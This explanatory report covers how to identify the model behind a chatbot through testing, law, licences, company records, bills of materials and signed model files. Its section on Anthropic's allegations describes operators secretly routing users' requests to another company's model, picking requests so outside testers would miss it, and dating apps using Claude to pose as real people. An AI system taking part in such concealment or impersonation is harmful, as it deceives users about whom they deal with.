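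5. Repeat the test on several days and keep every run. Zhu and Zhang found almost no average difference between days, but in a later round of five days, agreement on the worst day was 0.78, compared with 0.80 to 0.825 on the others. Repeats can also expose an unreliable match, as they did for Parikh's DeepSeek endpoint. Repeating a test only until it gives the expected answer would defeat the purpose.

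6. Count unusable answers separately. Refusals, empty replies and server errors don't show that a service is running the wrong model.

The tester can then report one of four results.

| Result | When to report it |
|---|---|
| Match | The score passes the upper threshold on every day |
| No match | The score falls below the lower threshold on every day |
| Inconclusive | The score falls between the thresholds, or the days disagree |
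| No valid measurement | There are too few usable answers, or no reference for the advertised model |

How the tester treats unusable answers can change the result. On Zhu and Zhang's own quiet server, agreement was 0.987 among properly formed rankings but 0.928 if malformed ones counted as disagreements. Parikh left out eight endpoints, of which four returned no data and four advertised a model for which there was no usable profile. Counting those eight as mismatches would have raised the failure rate from 4 per cent to nearly 12. Chen likewise left out the pairs of models that returned too few token counts.

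## What companies must disclose by law or licence

Most places, including the European Union and the United States, have no general law that makes operators tell users which base model a chatbot runs on. China's rules come closest, but the name they require may be only a brand. Most other disclosure laws either make a company say that its chatbot is an AI, or make developers publish facts about a model but not a list of the products that use it.

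### China's two lists

China's Interim Measures on generative AI (国家网信办, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an official filing before launch. A company whose app directly calls someone else's filed model, through its programming interface or in some other way, can use a shorter procedure called registration. A filed model receives a filing number, and a registered app receives a "launch number".

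The regulator receives far more information than the public does. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), lists what companies must submit, including details of the training data, the rules for labelling it, the blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Companies registering an app can leave out the security assessment report. Applicants also supply two kinds of test account, one with the extra content filters and one without. An official could compare them to see which refusals come from the filters. Testers outside the company usually can't distinguish these from the model's own refusals.

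The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes the names of approved services every few months. Its latest notice is *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. The earlier totals in the table come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

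| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations more than doubled in ten months. In September and October, local offices registered 224 apps, and 133 services completed a filing. A growing share of the listed products therefore runs on a model that another filing already covers.

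The November notice also contains the display rule. Apps that are already live should state which filed or registered service they use, including the model's name and its filing or launch number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. An investigator can look up the number in the published lists to find the company that obtained it.

It isn't entirely clear how binding this is. The notice uses 应, which normally marks an obligation in Chinese legal drafting, but it mentions no penalty. Digital Policy Alert attributes the rule to the Interim Measures, but the Measures contain no such sentence. The Guangzhou guide says only that companies "may" (可) show the number. A separate regulation on synthetic content requires companies to display a filing number, but that number is for an algorithm, and companies needn't show a model's name with it. An operator whose app shows no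 model name may therefore be breaking the rule or following local advice.

Even a correct entry can leave the base model unnamed. On 15 July 2026 the regulator announced seven filings for AI services that run on phones. One was "Apple Intelligence", filed by Apple's technology development company in Shanghai for use on iPhones. *国行苹果AI功能完成备案，合作方包括阿里* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, added that Apple's partners included Alibaba, based on the outlet's own reporting and an earlier remark by Alibaba's chairman. The report took only a brand, a legal entity, a date and a device from the filing. These details are good evidence of who is responsible for the service, but they don't show whose weights it uses.

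Wren would probably need a separate filing in China, because the contractor's fine-tune differs from the model someone else filed. Larkfield could then list the model as "Wren", and a user who checked the filing number would learn little about the base model. Companion apps face extra rules. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that measures on human-like AI services took effect in July. One such service completed its filing in September or October.

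China acts against unlisted products. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes a campaign that began in April 2026, with missing filings and registrations among its targets. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, and Huawei began checking filings in its app store. These products had broken many rules, including those on labelling AI-generated content, so the figure doesn't show how many were unfiled.

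### Legal roles in Europe and California

The same company can fall into several legal categories. Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Larkfield is therefore a provider even though it trained no model. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its work. California's laws divide the same supply chain differently.

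| Company | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | "Frontier developer", if training took more than 10²⁶ operations |
| The contractor that fine-tuned it | Usually no separate role | Probably a "developer", because fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification |
| Larkfield | Provider of an AI system | "Operator" of a companion chatbot, and probably a "developer" too |
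| A clinic that offers Wren to patients | Deployer | Depends on whether the clinic or Larkfield makes Wren available |

These labels matter because a duty on one company may not apply to another. A law that requires the base model's developer to publish a report doesn't require Larkfield to name that developer.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU amended the act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not delay the basic duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI. The law takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated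 in October 2026.

| Duty | Who informs whom | Does it name the base model? | Public? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a chatbot is an AI | System provider to user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Technical information for companies building on a model | Model provider to those companies | It describes the model they are buying | No | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Model provider to the public | Yes, including any parent model | Yes | Yes, though older models have until August 2027 |
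| Database of high-risk systems | System provider to the public | Not required | Mostly | No, the main rules start in December 2027 |

The first duty, in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, is for providers to design chatbots so that people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. The article took effect at the start of August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Larkfield could comply by putting "Wren is an AI" on Wren's opening screen, without naming another company.

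Article 53 requires a company that supplies a general-purpose model to give documentation to those who want to build it into their own products. It must cover, among other things, the model's design and number of parameters, its release date, its licence, the tasks it suits, and the type and origin of its training data. Larkfield could use these documents to check what it was buying. The public has no right to see them, and the article lets suppliers protect trade secrets. Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk".

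The public summary of training content is more useful to an outsider. The European Commission's template has fields for the model's name and version and, if the model was made by modifying another, the original's name. The summary is the only EU document in the table meant to tell the public which earlier model a model is based on, and the open-source exemption doesn't remove the requirement to publish it.

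Few fine-tunes will ever need one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose Wren's parent has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

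6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If the contractor then trained it on 5,000 dialogues of 1,000 tokens each, 5 million tokens in all, the fine-tuning used

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

That is a millionth of the threshold, yet fine-tuning on 5,000 affectionate dialogues can change how a companion chatbot behaves towards a lonely user. The threshold measures effort, which is a poor guide to how much the chatbot's behaviour has changed.

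Cursor's Composer 2 is at the other extreme. If Cursor's account is right, the company trained it with about three times the computation that went into the Kimi base, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor would then be the provider of a new model in the EU, and its summary should name Kimi K2.5.

The database of high-risk systems will help with a narrower group of products. The act treats AI as high-risk in areas such as hiring, education, credit and border control. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could qualify, but a companion like Wren normally wouldn't. Each entry will give the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name, its purpose and a short description of how it works. An investigator could use these details to find the operator, but the entry doesn't have to name the base model. Entries for law enforcement and migration will be in a non-public section.

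Enforcement began only recently, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Officials can now also demand documents that the public never sees.

### State chatbot laws and California's transparency acts

In the United States, disclosure rules for chatbots come mostly from state law. New York and California both regulate companion chatbots, mainly to keep users from mistaking a program for a person or coming to harm, and neither state's law requires operators to name the model. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every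 three hours for users the operator knows are minors. It also requires operators to publish how they respond to users who talk about suicide.

Three other California laws cover models and their output.

| Law | Who must disclose | What the public sees | Does it link a product to its base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A report on each new or substantially modified model | No |
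| AB 2013 | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use | A summary of the datasets used | Not directly |
| SB 942 | Makers of systems with more than a million monthly users | Hidden data in images, video and audio | Sometimes |

AB 2013 is the most relevant to a small operator because it has no minimum size and its definition of a substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes how a system performs. If Wren is available in California, Larkfield probably has to post a summary of the data used to train it. The summary must state whether the datasets contain personal information, whether they were bought or licensed, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Those answers would help someone who suspects that the contractor trained Wren on users' private conversations, but they wouldn't show whether the users had agreed. The summary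 may also contain clues to the parent model, since Larkfield could describe the original training data by citing another company's documents, but the law doesn't require Larkfield to name the model.

SB 942 comes closest to labelling individual answers. Since August 2026, a large provider has had to embed its name, the name and version of its system, and the time of creation in the images, video and audio that its system makes. It must also offer a free tool for reading that information. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the company keep the system able to embed the information. If Wren used a large provider's image generator, its pictures might identify that provider. They might not reveal which model writes Wren's text, because the law doesn't cover text and Larkfield may well use a different model for pictures.

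### False claims about a model

A company that chooses to name its model must do so truthfully. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices under a law that long predates chatbots. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it generally presumes that an express claim matters to customers. Many states have similar laws, some of which let customers sue.

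The endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest candidate for FTC action among the cases so far. If the host was running Gemma 4, it made a false statement about what the customer was paying for, and loading the wrong file by mistake would not be a defence. The Alilo bunny's box is a harder case because the toy may have reached a ChatGPT model through an intermediary, so the FTC would first have to find out what the toy runs on.

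Omissions are harder to challenge legally than false statements. An omission is deceptive when it makes something the company did say misleading. Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning Kimi. A customer could argue that this description implied training from scratch, and Cursor could answer that most of the training was its own. A chatbot operator that makes no claim about its model has probably broken no deceptive-practice law, so a company that fears liability may decide that saying nothing is safest.

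### H.R. 8094

A bill in Congress, H.R. 8094, would add a public link between some products and their base models. *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 26 March. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Mike Lawler. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will probably have to start again.

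The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would have the FTC write the detailed rules within a year, and they would apply 90 days later. A "foundation model" would generally need at least a billion parameters. A company that offers one, or services from one, would be covered if the model meets any of four conditions:

- it performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, consumer protection or civil rights, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
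- it has more than 10 million monthly users, counting those who reach it through other companies' products;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning by the company.

Covered companies would publish the model's version, release date, knowledge cutoff and past changes, along with its test results and a summary of its training data. Similar information would appear in machine-readable form on a central FTC website. A tester could use these disclosures to build a list of candidate models, and the official cutoff dates would make questions about recent events more useful.

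Under a clause on derived models, a company whose covered model is "derived from or built upon" another must publish the address of the base model's disclosure page. The clause covers companies that download the base model and expressly includes products that use it through a programming interface. The company must also describe any significant retraining it has done.

This would apply only if both the product and its base model were covered, and a companion app with 200,000 users, built on a modest model, probably wouldn't be. Its users would count towards the base model's 10 million, but that would place a duty on the base model's developer, not on the app.

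The other gap is the exemption for a "fully open-source model", a term the bill doesn't define. If it means any model with downloadable weights, Kimi, Qwen and GLM would all be exempt. An exempt model needs no disclosure page, so a company that built on one would have nothing to link to. That would leave out the kind of case that caused the arguments over Composer 2. If the term also requires public training data and code, few leading models would qualify and the gap would be small. The FTC might define the term in its rules, but it would be safer for Congress to add a one-sentence definition to the bill.

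The bill would let companies redact information to protect security or comply with federal law, as long as they marked and justified each redaction. Trade secrets would not be a separate ground for redaction. The FTC could penalise violations as it does unfair or deceptive practices, after giving a company at least 14 days' notice that the law covers it. Small businesses would get help with compliance and a three-month grace period.

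### What model licences require

Some developers publish their weights on condition that users give them credit. These clauses can reveal a base model when no law does.

| Licence | When it requires credit | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | The product has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue | "Kimi K2.5", prominently, in the product's interface |
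| Llama 3.1 and later | A company distributes or makes available Llama, a derivative, or a product that contains either | "Built with Llama" on a website, interface, blog post, about page or in documentation |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | A company distributes copies | The licence and existing notices, included with the copies |

Meeting either Kimi threshold is enough to trigger the disclosure requirement. The monthly revenue threshold equals $240 million a year, and Cursor had announced more than $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025. Under the standard licence, Cursor should therefore have shown "Kimi K2.5" in its interface once Composer 2 was running there. Leaving Kimi out of the launch post wasn't a breach, since the clause applies to the interface.

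However, Cursor may not have been using the standard licence. Moonshot says Cursor got access through a commercial partnership, and a model developer can waive its own attribution terms in a private contract. Neither company has published the agreement, so the claim that Cursor broke Kimi's licence is unproven.

Llama's clause applies to much smaller companies because it has no revenue threshold. If Wren descends from Llama 3.1, Larkfield must display "Built with Llama", though it can do so on an about page that few users may read. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out also need a separate licence from Meta.

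The Llama licence also requires anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train a model, and then makes that model available, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The rule covers distillation as well as fine-tuning, so a model called "Llama-Something" may have been trained only on Llama's answers and contain none of its weights.

Many open models, including DeepSeek R1 and the open Qwen3 models, use the MIT or Apache licence. These licences require notices only when someone passes on a copy, so an operator that runs such a model on a server and sends users only text doesn't have to tell them where the model came from. The notices sometimes survive in published code, as the Qwen team's copyright line did in Huawei's Pangu release.

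Generally, only the licensor can enforce these terms, not the chatbot's users, and it may prefer to keep a large customer. The absence of a "Built with Llama" notice is therefore weak evidence that a product doesn't use Llama. An unprompted notice is stronger evidence that it does, because few companies would advertise a licence obligation they didn't have. Contracts for closed models can restrict disclosure instead. OpenAI's requires customers to get permission before announcing that they use its technology.

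### Whether operators should have to name their models

The main argument for naming models publicly is that people need this information once someone finds a fault. If researchers discover that a model gives children dangerous instructions, a regulator needs to know which toys and apps use it. The Kumma bear's dangerous answers varied with the model it was set to use, so a parent who had read PIRG's findings would have needed to know the setting. Public naming would also let a company answer a false accusation quickly and give testers a specific claim to verify.

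Companies have a fair claim to keep some things secret, such as a system prompt or private dataset that can take months to create. In December 2025, xAI sued California, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to give away trade secrets. The case for keeping a base model's name secret is weaker, because a competitor with programming access can often identify the model with a few dozen one-word questions. Ordinary customers can't easily do the same, so the secrecy mainly affects them.

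The security objection is stronger, because an attacker who knows the model can practise on a private copy without triggering any alarms. But attackers can also run identification tests, and a good guess is enough because a failed attack has few consequences for them. Secrecy may slow them down, but it shouldn't be a product's main defence. A rule could exempt systems where a short delay might matter, such as those that control a power grid.

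The most practical difficulty is that the models keep changing, so a dated list would work better than a single "powered by" label, which would often be wrong. Larkfield could name each base model that Wren may use, say whether anyone has fine-tuned it, and add a line whenever that changes. This would take little work, because somebody at Larkfield already has to enter each model's name in the configuration. The list wouldn't show which model wrote a particular reply, but a complainant could narrow it down by date.

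An operator may still list the wrong model by honest mistake, as anyone who unknowingly used the suspect Maverick endpoint would have done. A law requiring companies to name their models would therefore have to cover hosts and routers too, or the public would learn only which model the operator ordered.

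## Getting the answer from company records

Unlike outside tests, company records can show which model wrote a particular reply. They are usually spread across several companies, and some may be kept for only a few weeks, so an investigator needs to know which records to request and ask for them early.

### Following one reply through the logs

Suppose a parent complains about a reply that Wren sent at 21:14 UTC on 14 November 2026. Larkfield's request log, an automatic list of the messages its server handled, includes the time, the account and a request number. It may also include a model name, but often this is only a label such as "wren-chat", which lets engineers replace the model without changing the app. The investigator then has to use other records to find out which weights the label referred to at that time.

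| Record | Who holds it | What it might show | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request logs | Larkfield, the router and the host each keep their own | "wren-chat" answered the message at 21:14:07 | Days or weeks for the text, often months for times and token counts |
| Routing rules and router log | Larkfield or the routing company | The usual host was working, so the router didn't use the backup model | Old rules survive only if someone saved them |
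| Deployment history | The host | Since 2 November, "wren-chat" had meant the weights file with checksum 5c1e | Often as long as the service runs |
| System prompt versions | Larkfield | Version 41 was in use | Years if engineers store prompts with their code, but an edit made on a web page may erase the old text |
| Training records | The contractor | File 5c1e came from a training run that started with model X | Settings may last for years, but checkpoints are large and companies often delete them |
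| Invoices and usage records | Larkfield and its suppliers | The host billed for 61 million tokens in November | Usually several years, for tax reasons |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the checksum, so matching checksums show that the host loaded the file the contractor delivered.

Retention periods vary with each company's policy and contracts. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept text for up to 30 days when business customers sent it through its programming interface. Some customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the supplier doesn't store the text after answering. The remaining details, such as token counts, can still be useful, as OpenRouter's were in the Maverick case.

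A log can also be wrong. If someone at the Maverick host loaded Gemma under Llama's name, the host's log would probably list Llama for every reply. Invoices are a useful check because another company wrote them. If Larkfield's log lists only model X but a supplier billed the company for model Y, Larkfield has to explain the difference. Some researchers propose hardware that certifies which file a host has loaded, which would reduce the need to trust its log.

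### The FTC's questions to companion companies

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for a study. In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to send such orders to seven companies. *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* (Truță, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered questions and demands, mostly about children, advertising and harm. These parts would help identify a model:

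| Item | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| 11(a) | "the relevant AI Model for each AI Companion Product or Service", with dates and the name of any outside developer |
| 11(c) | How it trained, fine-tuned and tested each product before launch |
| 11(e) | The system prompts and other data that customise the 25 most popular characters in each age group |
| 11(h) | "the role of any third parties in generating or refining Outputs", with their names |
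| 22(c) | How long it keeps users' data, and which third parties receive it |

Companies must also hand over their agreements with the third parties they name under item 11. If Larkfield had received the order, its answers should have revealed the base model's developer and probably the hosting firm.

Other parts of the order are worth copying. The questions cover the period from 1 January 2022, and "describe in detail" includes dating every material change, so an answer should provide a history. An official must swear to the answers, which are due within 45 days. Within the first 14 days, the company must say which questions it can't fully answer and give the name and address of whoever holds the missing information.

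The order doesn't require companies to say which model answered any particular message, and it doesn't mention routing rules. A company that sent a tenth of its messages to a second model would have to name that model, but wouldn't have to say when the model was used. The FTC also told companies not to hand over communications that federal privacy law protects.

The public may learn little from the answers, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says that the FTC can go to federal court if a company doesn't comply with the order, and that a company can petition the FTC to limit or cancel it. The firm also says the FTC doesn't use the answers for law enforcement, although a study can influence later cases. To investigate a suspected violation, the FTC would normally use a civil investigative demand, which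 can require documents, written answers and testimony.

### Powers in Europe

The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, through a programming interface or by examining the source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

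These powers apply to the developer of Wren's base model. Larkfield would normally answer to a national market surveillance authority, which can demand documents and information about a product's supply chain. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, which normally won't include companion apps. Larkfield might therefore have deleted Wren's logs before the authority used its right to see them.

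Data protection authorities can already act against companion apps, because the conversations contain personal data. They can order an operator and its suppliers to provide any information they need for an investigation. In 2025, Italy's authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million and opened a second investigation into how Luka had trained the model.

A European user can also ask the operator who has received their personal data. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a company must normally name the actual recipients when asked. The operator has a month to reply, or longer in complicated cases. It might name Wren's hosting firm, but it doesn't have to say which model that firm runs.

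### State investigations and lawsuits

US state attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands under state consumer protection laws. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general sent them to Meta and Character Technologies while investigating whether the companies had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. An attorney general can use such a demand to ask about one product or one complaint in more detail than the FTC did in its study.

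A user who sues can obtain records through discovery, the stage in which each side must share relevant evidence with the other. The user's lawyers can demand documents and sworn written answers from the operator and question its staff under oath. The lawyers can also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, such as Wren's hosting firm. A subpoena to a contractor in another country may take many months or fail.

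A model's origin can affect who is legally responsible. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component of the chatbot. Training records and technology agreements would have been central to deciding that claim, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the evidence never reached a jury. Documents from discovery often stay private unless someone files them in open court.

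A court can also stop a company from deleting its logs. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September 2025, and the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order covered many people who had nothing to do with the case, including some who had deleted their chats. A request about one user's conversation is much easier to justify. It should include that user's written consent, because US privacy law may otherwise prevent a company from giving the text to a private litigant.

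### The allegations against Moonshot and DeepSeek

Sometimes an upstream supplier, a company further along the message's path, volunteers what its records show. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* alleged that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. Those customers thought Moonshot's Kimi or a DeepSeek model was answering. Anthropic says both companies also collected Claude's reasoning to train their own models.

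According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The great majority of the requests went to Opus, one of the more capable Claude models. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) reports much larger numbers of user inputs, 23 million from Moonshot and 12.1 million from DeepSeek, but those are Anthropic's totals for all the exchanges in each company's distillation campaign. Anthropic gives no separate count of the requests that DeepSeek forwarded.

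DeepSeek's alleged method would have been very hard to detect from outside. Anthropic says DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text showing that they came from coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, then forwarded the requests of selected users. Someone testing DeepSeek's ordinary chat app would have found nothing wrong, and even a tester who used one of the coding tools might not have been selected.

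Anthropic could see what those users couldn't because the requests reached its servers. It had the text of each request, the account that sent it and Claude's answer, and it could compare thousands of accounts at once. Moonshot's 300,000 requests come to fewer than six per account per day, so no single account would have stood out for its volume.

The same report describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised their service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote messages for more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and no individual conversation revealed the deception. Anthropic could still see only part of the operation, because other companies' models suggested replies for the real people on the apps and produced the profile pictures.

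Anthropic's records of the Moonshot case have limits too. They can't show what share of Kimi's traffic Moonshot forwarded, since Anthropic never received the rest. They also don't directly show what appeared on users' screens, though Anthropic could infer this from longer conversations in which a user replied to something Claude had written. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did, but it did consider what users saw, since it says it found no sign that a third company, Xiaomi, had shown Claude's answers to its users.

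The report is inconsistent about whether customers knew their requests were being rerouted. It says generally that labs did this "without the knowledge or permission of those users", but also says it is unclear whether Moonshot had told its customers.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the allegations. It competes with both companies, and the claim that their customers were sometimes receiving Claude's answers makes its product look better. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) notes that Anthropic is both the accuser and Claude's supplier. It also reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation lets competitors shorten their research and perhaps charge less.

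This interest doesn't make the allegations false. They are specific, and Anthropic has first-hand records of what reached its servers. It published web domains and a network address for the dating apps, but no log entries from the Moonshot or DeepSeek cases that others could check. Outside researchers had already asked for better evidence in a related dispute about how Moonshot trained a model, rather than which model answered its customers. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that these researchers saw a lack of evidence for American claims that Moonshot had used distillation.

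Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly by 22 September, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to 林, and DeepSeek did not respond to a query sent outside office hours.

That day, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Stan adds that the regulator had summoned all seven companies named in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at these two, but had not decided on any penalty.

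The investigation isn't independent support for the allegations, because Anthropic's report prompted it. It may also have had a diplomatic purpose, as Dellinger suggests, since China's president was about to visit the United States. But the regulator is well placed to obtain the missing evidence, which includes DeepSeek's routing rules, Moonshot's request logs and any payments to the services that supplied the accounts. If Moonshot's logs showed requests going to an outside service at the times Anthropic received them, the case would be very strong.

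The services in between may also have copies. Anthropic says that some resellers save conversations and sell them to AI companies, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought some. A reseller could therefore still have a conversation that the operator has deleted, though an investigator might struggle to find out who runs the reseller.

### A model request

A regulator or lawyer could send Larkfield the following request about the reply of 14 November. A regulator would add the legal power it relies on, and a lawyer would attach the user's consent. The request covers the month before the reply, to include recent changes to the model, and the two weeks after it, to include any quick correction.

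> This request concerns the reply that Wren sent to account [number] at 21:14 UTC on 14 November 2026. It covers 15 October to 30 November 2026 unless an item says otherwise. Please suspend any automatic deletion of these records today. Please send: (1) the log entries for every message in that conversation, with times, request numbers, model names and token counts; (2) the routing and fallback rules in force on 14 November, and the records showing which host and model answered each message; (3) the deployment history of every model named in items 1 and 2, with the date of each change and the checksum of each weights file you hold or can obtain; (4) every version of the system prompt, sampling settings and output filters, with the dates of use; (5) for each model in item 3, whatever the date: the name, version and source of its base model, the company that carried out any further training,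 the training settings and a list of the datasets; (6) invoices and usage records from every company that supplied a model, hosting or routing; and (7) the name and address of anyone else who holds a record listed above that you do not have. Please send item 7 within 14 days. Please send the other items within 45 days, with a sworn statement from the person who collected them that explains any gaps.

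## Proposals for tracing a model through the supply chain

A request like the one to Larkfield makes a company piece together its supply chain after a complaint. Most of the answers would already exist if each company had recorded its own part when it made or changed the model. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed several kinds of record, including some whose contents readers cannot check for themselves.

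### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists each component of a program with its supplier and version, so a company can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its products. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX.

SPDX (2024) can record a component's creator, supplier and distributor, which may be three different companies. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the fields that describe a model, including optional ones for its type, limitations, training and energy use. The format's AI profile requires the licence that the record's author believes applies, so a record that gives a licence but omits the training can still comply.

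CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section where a developer can list a model's "ancestors". CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example record for a fictional speech model, which names the base model, gives the version and links to the base model's own record. MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Component::ModelCard*, the manual for a programming tool that writes these records, recommends attaching a model card to every model, with its training datasets and test results. A reader can follow the links from each model to its base model until they reach a developer who published no record or left out the base model.

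In 2025, German officials circulated a discussion paper on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The G7 countries and the EU followed in May 2026 with a list of minimum elements (G7, 2026), in work led by Italy and Germany. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the list will probably change as the technology does. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* adds that companies should use the list alongside the general rules for software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners revised those rules in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

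CyberScoop quotes CISA as calling the AI elements "not exhaustive or mandatory". Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that following the elements could help a company meet some of its duties under the EU's AI Act. But the guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't give a Wren subscriber the right to see a record, even if Larkfield has one.

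### A sample record

A short bill of materials for Wren might look like this. The companies are fictional, and real hashes, the codes that identify files, are much longer.

| Item | Entry on 10 November 2026 | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Wren, a companion app | Larkfield |
| Operator | Larkfield Ltd, with its company number | The company register |
| Base model | X, version 1.2, 8 billion parameters, hash 88d0 | X's developer |
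| Fine-tune | wren-chat, hash 5c1e, made from 88d0 with 5,000 dialogues | Tarn Studio, the contractor |
| System prompt | Version 41, hash 3fa7 | Larkfield |
| Host | Penfold Hosting, running 5c1e since 2 November | Penfold |
| Backup | Model Y, through a router | The routing company |

With this record, an investigator could name the base model and every company involved without sending Wren any test questions. They would still need the logs to find out whether wren-chat or the backup wrote a particular reply. The fine-tune and host entries are the weakest, because each depends on one company's claim, which few others can check.

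### Signing model files

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can practically make a second file with the same value. Anyone with a copy of X can calculate its hash and compare it with 88d0. But an intruder who replaced X on a download site could also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature prevents this. X's developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key.

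1. The developer calculates a hash for each file in the release and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The developer uses the private key to calculate a signature for the list.
3. The contractor downloads everything and uses the public key to check that the signature fits the list.
4. The contractor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

If both checks succeed, the files are exactly the ones the key's holder signed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way in April 2025.

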